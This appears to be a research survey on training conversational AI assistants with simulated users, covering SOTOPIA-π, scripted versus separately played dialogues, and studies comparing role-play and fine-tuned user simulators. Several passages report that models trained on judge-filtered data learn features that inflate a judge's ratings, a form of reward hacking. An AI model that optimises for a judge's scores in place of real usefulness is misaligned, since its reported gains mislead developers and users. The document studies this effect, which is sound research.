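*SOTOPIA* (2023) introduced a role-play environment in which two characters meet, each with a goal hidden from the other. In one scenario, Samuel wants to persuade his friend Mia to come on a weekend trip. The characters can speak, gesture, act or leave. A judge, either GPT-4 or a person, scores them on seven dimensions, including believability and how far each achieved its goal.

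*SOTOPIA-π* (Wang, Yu et al., 2024) used this environment to train Mistral-7B, a small open model. GPT-4 wrote 100 new scenarios per round of training, and different pairs of characters played each one ten times. In one form of training, GPT-4 played both characters and Mistral learned to imitate it. In the other, Mistral played both and learned from its own best conversations. GPT-4 rated from 0 to 10 how well each character achieved its goal, and a program kept the highest-rated performances. When Mistral learned from itself, the program kept the top 20% for each scenario.

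In the final test, each model had 28 conversations with GPT-3.5 in SOTOPIA's hardest scenarios. GPT-4 and people both rated how well the model achieved its goal.

| Model | GPT-4's rating | People's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B before training | 3.25 | 2.89 |
| Trained on its own conversations | 3.96 | 3.32 |
| Trained on GPT-4's conversations | 4.82 | 3.55 |
| Trained on GPT-4's, then its own | 5.71 | 4.29 |
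| GPT-4 | 5.89 | 5.25 |

The best trained model gained 2.46 points in GPT-4's ratings, nearly catching up with GPT-4, but 1.40 points in people's ratings, which left it about a point behind. With so few conversations, the gain in people's ratings narrowly missed statistical significance ($p = 0.059$), although people found the trained model significantly more believable. GPT-4 also became a less reliable judge as training went on. Its ratings correlated with people's at 0.76 for the original model and 0.58 for the best trained one.

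The filter probably caused this. Any judge makes mistakes, so selecting the highest-rated conversations also favors those the judge overrated. The model then learns whatever features inflated the ratings, and if the same judge scores the final test, the inflated scores look like progress.

People also rated how well the other character, played by GPT-3.5, achieved its goals. Its score rose from 2.98 when it faced the original Mistral to 5.55 when it faced the best trained one, a bigger gain than Mistral's. Against GPT-4, it scored only 3.64. Wang and colleagues infer that the trained model makes it more likely that both sides get what they want. The trained model may also give too much away, which would cost a company money if it used the model to handle refunds.

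### When one model writes both sides

In SOTOPIA, each character has its own prompt, which leaves out the other's goal. A simpler method is to have one model write the whole conversation as a script. In *Is this the real life?*, Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024) compared these two methods with a third, in which two models play the characters but can see each other's goals and secrets. They ran 450 conversations for each combination of method and model, and GPT-4 rated how well the characters achieved their goals.

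| Method | GPT-3.5 | Mixtral |
|---|---|---|
| Two models with private information | 6.95 | 7.49 |
| Two models that see each other's information | 7.45 | 8.30 |
| One model writes both sides | 8.44 | 8.40 |

When separate models played the two characters, letting each model see the other character's information closed about a third of the gap with scripts for GPT-3.5, and nearly nine-tenths of it for Mixtral. So scripts do better partly because the model writing them knows both characters' secrets, and the rest of their advantage comes from its control over both characters.

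In one kind of scenario, strangers at a party try to find out whether they have a friend in common, and each has a private list of friends. In one script, a stranger says a few words about the party and asks, "do you know Jacob?", and Jacob is the mutual friend. On average, the mutual friend's name came up 13% of the way through a script and 39% of the way through a conversation between separate models. In another kind of scenario, a buyer and a seller bargained, and they reached a deal in 94% of the scripts and 30% of the conversations between separate models.

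Human judges also found the scripts more natural, partly because the separate models were too wordy. A developer selecting training data for believability would therefore choose the scripts.

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 1,252 scripts to test what a model learns from such data, then had it converse with only its own character's information. Its average goal score rose from 6.95 to 7.93, and its conversations became about as natural as the scripts. It also closed 93% of its sales, but it barely improved at finding mutual friends. In one conversation, it asked about Chris and then Demetrius, as if one of them had to be a mutual friend. It had learned the scripts' style and agreeableness, but training couldn't give it the information the scriptwriter had.

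### Selling a chair

When one model writes both sides of a conversation, a character can act on information that only the other character should have. In one SOTOPIA scenario, someone is selling an antique chair for $100 to a buyer who wants it for $80. Suppose the seller also has a private minimum, equally likely to be $50, $60 or $70. A model that writes both sides has access to this minimum. If it has the buyer open with exactly that amount and the seller accept, every script would end with a sale at the lowest price the seller would take.

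The developer then trains a buyer on these scripts. The buyer's prompt correctly leaves out the seller's minimum, but the scriptwriter put that number in the buyer's lines, so training rewards the model for producing a number it has no way to work out. If the model imitates the scripts, it offers $50, $60 and $70 equally often, whatever the seller's minimum is. With an independent seller, nine outcomes are then equally likely.

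| Buyer's offer | Seller's minimum is $50 | Seller's minimum is $60 | Seller's minimum is $70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | Lowest possible price | Seller refuses | Seller refuses |
| $60 | Buyer pays $10 too much | Lowest possible price | Seller refuses |
| $70 | Buyer pays $20 too much | Buyer pays $10 too much | Lowest possible price |

The opening offer was perfect in every script but is perfect in only a third of these sales. A sensible buyer would start low and see how the seller reacts. The scripts contain no examples of this because their writer did not need to find anything out.

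If the seller's minimum is $90 and the buyer won't go above $80, the buyer should leave. But a scriptwriter told to satisfy both characters may make one of them give in, and a filter that keeps conversations with high goal scores will remove many where the buyer leaves. A seller trained on the remaining conversations learns to accept $80. This fits the jump from 30% to 93% in Zhou and colleagues' experiment. They attribute the jump to an agreeable style, not to better negotiation.

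Conversations between separate models may not be realistic either. The experiment included no human bargainers, so it can't show whether real people would agree closer to 94% or 30% of the time. But giving each character a separate prompt at least keeps one character's secrets out of the other's lines.

Hidden knowledge matters less when no character needs to find anything out. In *Self-Alignment of Large Language Models via Monopolylogue-Based Social Scene Simulation*, Pang et al. have one model play everyone an answer might affect, so that it can consider the consequences before it responds. They then fine-tune the model on the results. Although the model writes every part, it isn't pretending to lack information that a real assistant would have to ask for.

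### What these systems took from generative agents

*LLM-Augmented Digital Twin for Policy Evaluation in Short-Video Platforms* (2026) traces a line of work from the simulated Reddit communities of 2022, through Smallville, to simulated societies that train models. All of this work uses personas and interaction. Liu and colleagues also kept a version of the memory stream, which used embeddings to retrieve an agent's old answers.

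CAMEL and SOTOPIA leave out most of the rest of Smallville's 2023 architecture, including daily plans and reflections. CAMEL's trader has no memory beyond the current conversation, and SOTOPIA's characters have jobs, personalities and secrets but no record of earlier meetings. These omissions are reasonable, since a training example may be only a few messages long.

Zhou and colleagues examined Smallville's public code and found that the initial version generated conversations in a way similar to a script, although Park and colleagues describe generating them line by line. A later version used a different function. Zhou and colleagues recommend that researchers always report how much each simulated character can see.

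### Simulated users in current training data

The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes using simulated users to train a language model, Solar Open, to work with software tools. Its developers built two simulators. One creates complicated single tasks with explicit criteria for success and produced 161,608 training examples of about 8,000 tokens each. The other creates longer conversations in which a simulated user refines a request, asks about intermediate results and guides the assistant.

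The developers report that training on simulated data alone, without dedicated reinforcement learning, was enough for the model to score 60 points on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. This shows that the model learned useful skills from the data. But the benchmark's customers are also simulated, so the model may have learned habits that work better with them than with real customers.

Other developers have added a third model to simulate tools, such as the database a shop's assistant searches. In *ToolMind Technical Report* (2025), one model writes the user's messages, another replies and calls tools, and a third makes up the tools' results. The simulated user has an underlying goal instead of an exact request, since people express the same goal in many ways. *MUA-RL* (2025) uses a similar three-model setup to teach a model the basics before reinforcement learning with a simulated user.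 Both human experts and a language model check its transcripts, a sensible precaution given how far GPT-4's ratings drifted from people's in SOTOPIA-π.

Another precaution is to decide the right outcome before the conversation starts. According to *WRIT* (2026), a system called APIGen-MT writes a blueprint of each task, including the correct actions, and then has models act out the task. A program can check whether the assistant took those actions, so the filter doesn't have to depend on a judge's opinion of the conversation.

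Researchers still use scripts, despite Zhou and colleagues' results. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025) prompts one model to write a whole conversation between "Human and Assistant", about as long as a given example. This is fine for teaching a model the format of a tool call. But when the assistant has to discover what the user wants, a model writing both sides may let the assistant use information that only the user should have, as happened with the chair seller.

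*PersonaForge* (2026) identifies a more basic weakness in training data for tool use, which are often built as if the user's first message contained everything the assistant needs. In the real sessions it analyses, users add requirements and change direction, and they explicitly ask for corrections in 38.7% of sessions with more than one turn. A training conversation that ends as soon as the assistant has carried out the opening request contains no example of a user saying the result is wrong.

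## Training an assistant with simulated users and testing it on people

An assistant trained on finished transcripts can't learn how users would react to its own replies. Developers can instead have it talk to a simulated user during training, so that a bad reply leads to a worse conversation and a lower score. Schatzmann and colleagues trained their tourist-information system this way in 2007, but they used only one simulator, so they couldn't tell whether a more realistic one would have produced a better system.

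In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained several copies of the same assistant, changing only the simulated user, and had 283 people choose between the resulting assistants. They propose judging a simulator by how well the assistants it trains serve real people, because developers increasingly want simulators for this purpose.

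### How the assistant learns

Each practice conversation has an aim, such as making a text more concise, which a language model summarised from a real WildChat conversation. The simulated user is given the aim, but the assistant isn't. The assistant replies to the user's opening message, the simulated user responds, and they continue until the simulated user ends the conversation or the assistant has replied five times. Two other language models then read the aim and the whole conversation, and each scores the assistant's helpfulness from 0 to 10. The reward is the average of their scores.

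The training method, called group relative policy optimization, runs several conversations from the same starting point (five in this experiment) and compares their rewards. If conversation $j$ has reward $r_j$, and the group has mean $\bar r$ and standard deviation $s$, the conversation's advantage is

$$A_j = \frac{r_j - \bar r}{s}$$

The program makes the assistant more likely to produce the replies from conversations with a positive advantage and less likely to produce those from conversations with a negative one. If the five rewards are 8, 6, 6, 5 and 5, the mean is 6, so the assistant becomes more likely to write what it wrote in the conversation that scored 8. Suh and colleagues ran roughly 100,000 practice conversations for each assistant, which took about three days on eight graphics processors.

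The assistant can learn only from differences that show up in these conversations. If the simulated Ruth always volunteers her order number, for example, asking for it never raises the score. The assistant also gets no practice with a customer who ignores its question. When a real customer does this, the assistant is more likely to reply badly. The customer's reaction to that reply is even less like anything in the assistant's training, so the errors can build up.

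### Three role-players and a fine-tuned simulator

The assistant was a small open model, Qwen2.5, with 3 billion parameters. All four simulators in the main comparison started from the 14-billion-parameter version of the same model:

- **Plain role-play:** the model writes all of the user's messages. Its prompt tells it to be vague at first, make occasional mistakes and stick to its aim. Most earlier projects trained assistants with simulators like this.
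- **Role-play with a real opening:** the first message comes from a WildChat user, and the model role-plays the rest.
- **Role-play with personas:** the opening is again real, and the program randomly picks a description of the user for each conversation. The user might be impatient, type carelessly, or ask side questions that the assistant can't answer.
- **Fine-tuned:** the opening is real, and a model trained on WildChat users' messages, in the same way as UserLM, writes the rest.

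### What 283 people preferred

Each participant chose something to write, such as a blog post or a personal statement, and made some notes. They then wrote to two unnamed assistants at once, saw the replies side by side, and picked the better one. The conversation continued from the chosen reply for at least five turns. At least 90 participants compared each pair of assistants, making at least 450 choices in total. A tie counted as half a win.

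| Comparison | Win rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with plain role-play, against untrained | 50.6% | 46.5% to 54.9% |
| Trained with the fine-tuned simulator, against untrained | 58.1% | 54.3% to 61.8% |
| Fine-tuned simulator, against plain role-play | 57.3% | 53.4% to 61.1% |

Training the assistant for three days with a role-player produced no improvement that people could detect, while training it with the fine-tuned simulator produced a modest one. People often described the replies of the assistant trained with the simulator as more personal and more attentive to the conversation, though some found them too long when they wanted a short answer.

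This is the best evidence so far that the choice of simulator matters to real users, but it doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning. People tested only the plain role-player, which also wrote its own opening messages, while the fine-tuned simulator started from real ones. The 57.3% therefore combines the effects of real openings and more realistic follow-ups.

The side-by-side format also gives an assistant little chance to plan ahead. If it asks a question and the participant prefers the other assistant's draft, the conversation continues from that draft and the question goes unanswered. The study therefore compares individual replies better than it compares ways of running a whole conversation.

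### WildBench

Suh and colleagues compared all four simulators by testing the assistants trained with them on WildBench, a benchmark of 1,024 difficult tasks taken from WildChat conversations withheld from the public release. For each task, the assistant receives a real conversation up to the user's last message and writes the next reply. Three language models, none of which had acted as a judge in training, decide by majority vote whether the reply meets each of about eleven requirements. The assistant whose reply meets more requirements wins.

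| Simulator used in training | Requirements met | Win rate against untrained |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 51.1% | – |
| Plain role-play | 53.6% | 55.4% ± 2.7 |
| Role-play with a real opening | 56.6% | 59.9% ± 2.7 |
| Role-play with personas | 57.7% | 61.3% ± 2.7 |
| Fine-tuned | 61.5% | 68.4% ± 2.6 |

Starting the role-play with a real message more than doubled its benefit, from 2.5 percentage points to 5.5. Adding personas raised it to 6.6, nearly two-thirds of the 10.4 points gained with the fine-tuned simulator. A shop that has its customers' opening messages but not the rest of their chats could use those messages to make role-play a good deal more useful. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator still won 58.5% of its comparisons with the one trained with the best role-player.

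Making the role-player larger didn't help. With personas, the trained assistant's win rate against the untrained one was 61.3% when the original model played the user, 60.0% with a newer model of the same size, and 63.3% with a newer 32-billion-parameter model. None of these differences was statistically significant. With fine-tuned simulators of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, the win rates were 67.9%, 68.4% and 75.0%, and only the step to 32 billion made a clear difference. Suh and colleagues suggest that a larger role-player becomes more fluent but not more like a real user, while a larger fine-tuned model learns real users' behaviour more closely.

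The fine-tuned simulator was useful even though it often failed to convey what the simulated user wanted. Only 14.1% of its conversations were usable by the strict standard that Gul and colleagues later used for UserLM-2.0. An assistant may learn to write better blog posts from a simulator that leaves out part of its request, but that omission would do much more harm in customer service.

### Why maths and coding didn't improve

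The advantage over plain role-play was largest for creative writing, where the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator met 12.9 percentage points more of the requirements. The advantage was also large for role-playing and editing tasks, but there was no significant difference for maths and coding.

Suh and colleagues suggest that success in maths and coding depends mostly on whether the assistant can solve the problem. Practising conversation doesn't teach a small model maths or coding, and the judges rewarded general helpfulness instead of checking answers against a solution. In creative writing, the reply has to suit the particular user, which is closer to what the training rewarded. The scores on individual requirements support this explanation, because training with the fine-tuned simulator improved detail, clarity and cultural sensitivity, but not numerical accuracy or the correctness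 of code.

WildBench also gives every assistant the same conversation history, so an assistant that would have asked for a missing number earlier can't score higher for it. A live maths lesson, where the student may leave out part of the problem, could show a difference between assistants that WildBench doesn't measure.

### How far the result extends

WildBench and the fine-tuned simulator's training messages both come from WildChat. The conversations are different, but the assistant practised with an imitation of the same population that wrote the test. The study with people is a useful check because its participants had no connection to WildChat. In that study, the assistant's win rate against the untrained version was 58.1%, compared with 68.4% on WildBench. Even the lower figure may be too high for assistants in general, because participants did only writing tasks, and the simulator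 had helped most with creative writing on WildBench.

The reward and the WildBench scores also come from language models, which can share preferences that people don't have. The assistants were small, and a leading assistant that already handles conversation well might gain much less. Suh and colleagues found the same ranking of simulators with a 1.5-billion-parameter assistant, which makes a lucky training run a less likely explanation.

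A follow-up suggests that fine-tuning the simulator may matter less than the original experiment implies. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen assistant with smaller simulators that all started from real opening messages. The untrained assistant met 28.8% of WildBench's requirements. After training with an outside judge, it met 39.8% if the simulator was role-playing and 40.6% if it was fine-tuned. The corresponding figures for an assistant of this size in the original experiment were 33.5% untrained, 37.8% with a role-playing simulator and 42.9% with a fine-tuned one.

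The fine-tuned simulator was ahead in both experiments, but by 5.1 points in one and 0.8 in the other. The two teams used different simulators and judges, and Naous and colleagues rewarded each reply instead of the whole conversation. Any of these differences could explain why their role-player did so well.

The follow-up was mainly meant to remove the need for a separate judge. The researchers trained simulators to write a private assessment of each reply, including a rating from 1 to 5, before writing the user's next message. Using these ratings as the reward gave a score of 41.4% and cut the computation by more than half. But the simulators learned from assessments that another language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had inferred from WildChat conversations, not from users' own ratings.

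### Tests with unfamiliar simulators

Studies with people are expensive, so Suh and colleagues looked for a cheaper sign that an assistant has adapted too closely to the simulator it trained with. They tested each assistant with simulators it hadn't trained with, including a new one fine-tuned on later WildChat conversations. The table gives the judges' average scores, converted to a scale from 0 to 100.

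| Simulator used in the test | Untrained | Trained with plain role-play | Trained with personas | Trained with the fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain role-play | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Role-play with personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| New fine-tuned | 61.1 | 73.0 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

The assistant trained with plain role-play scores very well with its own training simulator but much worse with the fine-tuned simulators. A developer who tests an assistant only with the simulator that trained it would miss this drop. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator has the highest score in every row.

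This check ranks the assistants sensibly but still exaggerates their progress. Even with the new fine-tuned simulator, plain role-play appears to improve the assistant by 12 points, although people detected no improvement. One possible reason is that the same models supplied the reward and judged this test, so the assistant may have learned to write responses that those models score highly.

Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *MIMESIS*, used the same kind of test with a much stronger role-player. They trained agents in several simulated environments, with either GPT-5.5 or their own 9-billion-parameter simulator as the user. They trained this simulator on human conversations and people's own reports of what they were thinking, and to show 13 realistic behaviours, such as gradually raising its demands. When tested with nine simulators they hadn't trained with, the agents trained with the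 smaller simulator averaged 29.5, compared with 26.1 for those trained with GPT-5.5, and did better with every one. This supports the view that a more capable role-player isn't necessarily a better trainer. But the test users were all simulated too, so the result doesn't show how the agents would do with people.

### Training without a simulated user

A developer with enough real conversations to fine-tune a simulator could also train the assistant on them directly. Suh and colleagues tried this by giving the assistant a real WildChat conversation up to one of the user's messages. The assistant wrote the next reply, and the same judges scored it. Each example ended there, so no simulated user was needed.

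On WildBench, this assistant beat all three trained with role-players and tied with the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator (49.3% ± 2.8). Training with role-players was therefore worse than training without a simulated user, and much of the fine-tuned simulator's advantage may come from exposure to real messages.

WildBench suits this method, since in both the assistant writes one reply to a real conversation. In the longer tests with simulators, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored 0.9 to 2.2 points higher on the 100-point scale. That is a small gain for the work of building a simulator, but Suh and colleagues didn't include the simpler method in their study with people. In practice, the simpler method is limited because it can't reward the assistant for asking a question whose benefit comes two messages later.

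### Why role-play worked for CollabLLM

An earlier study, *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025), trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with GPT-4o-mini simulating the user. In a test with 201 people writing documents, satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the trained model than with the original, and people finished 10.4% faster.

The wording of the role-play prompt can't explain the different outcome, because Suh and colleagues took theirs from CollabLLM. A more likely explanation is the reward. To score a possible reply, CollabLLM's program simulates the next two turns several times and scores the conversations that result. For a document, the score is roughly

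$$R = S - \min(\lambda T, 1) + I$$

where $S$ is the similarity between the finished document and a goal document, $T$ is the number of tokens in the conversation, $\lambda$ is a small constant and $I$ is a judge's rating of how well the assistant engages with the user. A question about the tone of the conclusion can therefore earn a high reward if the answer leads to a better document. Rambling lowers the score.

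The goal document was an article that a person had written and published online. The simulated user's manner was therefore artificial but its goal was not, and the program could measure whether the assistant had identified that goal. When Wu and colleagues rewarded only the immediate helpfulness of each reply, the assistant did worse in simulated tests. Suh and colleagues' judges used a similar helpfulness scale but applied it to the whole conversation.

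The studies with people also differed. CollabLLM's participants each used one assistant for at least eight exchanges, so the assistant could benefit from the answers to its questions. They were told to answer those questions and not to paste in all their notes at once. These instructions suited an assistant trained to ask questions, and made the participants behave a little more like the simulated users. CollabLLM had also been trained on writing documents, the task participants used it for.

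Nobody has varied these features one at a time, so the reward is only the most plausible explanation. CollabLLM also didn't compare its role-played users with a fine-tuned simulator. It shows that training with role-played users can produce a better assistant, but a more realistic simulator might have produced an even better one.

### When the reward is a missing fact

A later experiment gives stronger evidence that the reward matters. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) trained an assistant to ask people about images they want a program to generate. They started with a detailed description of a photograph, hid up to 15 details, and turned the rest into a short request. A simulated user had the full description but answered only what the assistant asked. The reward was the share of hidden details that appeared in the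 assistant's final description. Another model checked for these details with yes-or-no questions such as "Is the car red?"

Training with simulated users raised this share from 27.7% to 78.2%. In a preregistered study, 76 people then tried to recreate photographs with the trained and untrained assistants. The trained one produced images closer to the originals, although people answered fewer of its questions (an average of 2.8 per image, compared with 4.9 for the untrained one). People also finished sooner with the trained assistant, even though its questions were longer.

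For this to work, the simulated user had to know things that the assistant didn't and reveal them only when asked, and the reward had to depend on whether the assistant learned them. The simulated user didn't have to sound human. A shop could train its assistant in the same way with a simulated Ruth who withholds her order number, provided that the shop rewards the correct refund rather than a judge's impression of the chat.

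Training with more difficult simulated users doesn't always produce a better assistant. M R and colleagues also trained an assistant with users who might stop answering at any moment. With impatient simulated users, it recovered 65.9% of the hidden details, slightly less than the 69.1% recovered by the assistant trained with patient ones. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) reports a similar result for agents that use tools. An agent that missed part of the user's reply during training served less forthcoming users no better than one trained with ideal users.

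In both experiments, the difficulty was largely outside the assistant's control. The impatient user's limit was fixed before the conversation, so asking good questions couldn't make that user stay longer. But M R and colleagues suspect that their human participants stopped answering once they felt they had said enough. If so, better questions would change how long a person needs to stay.
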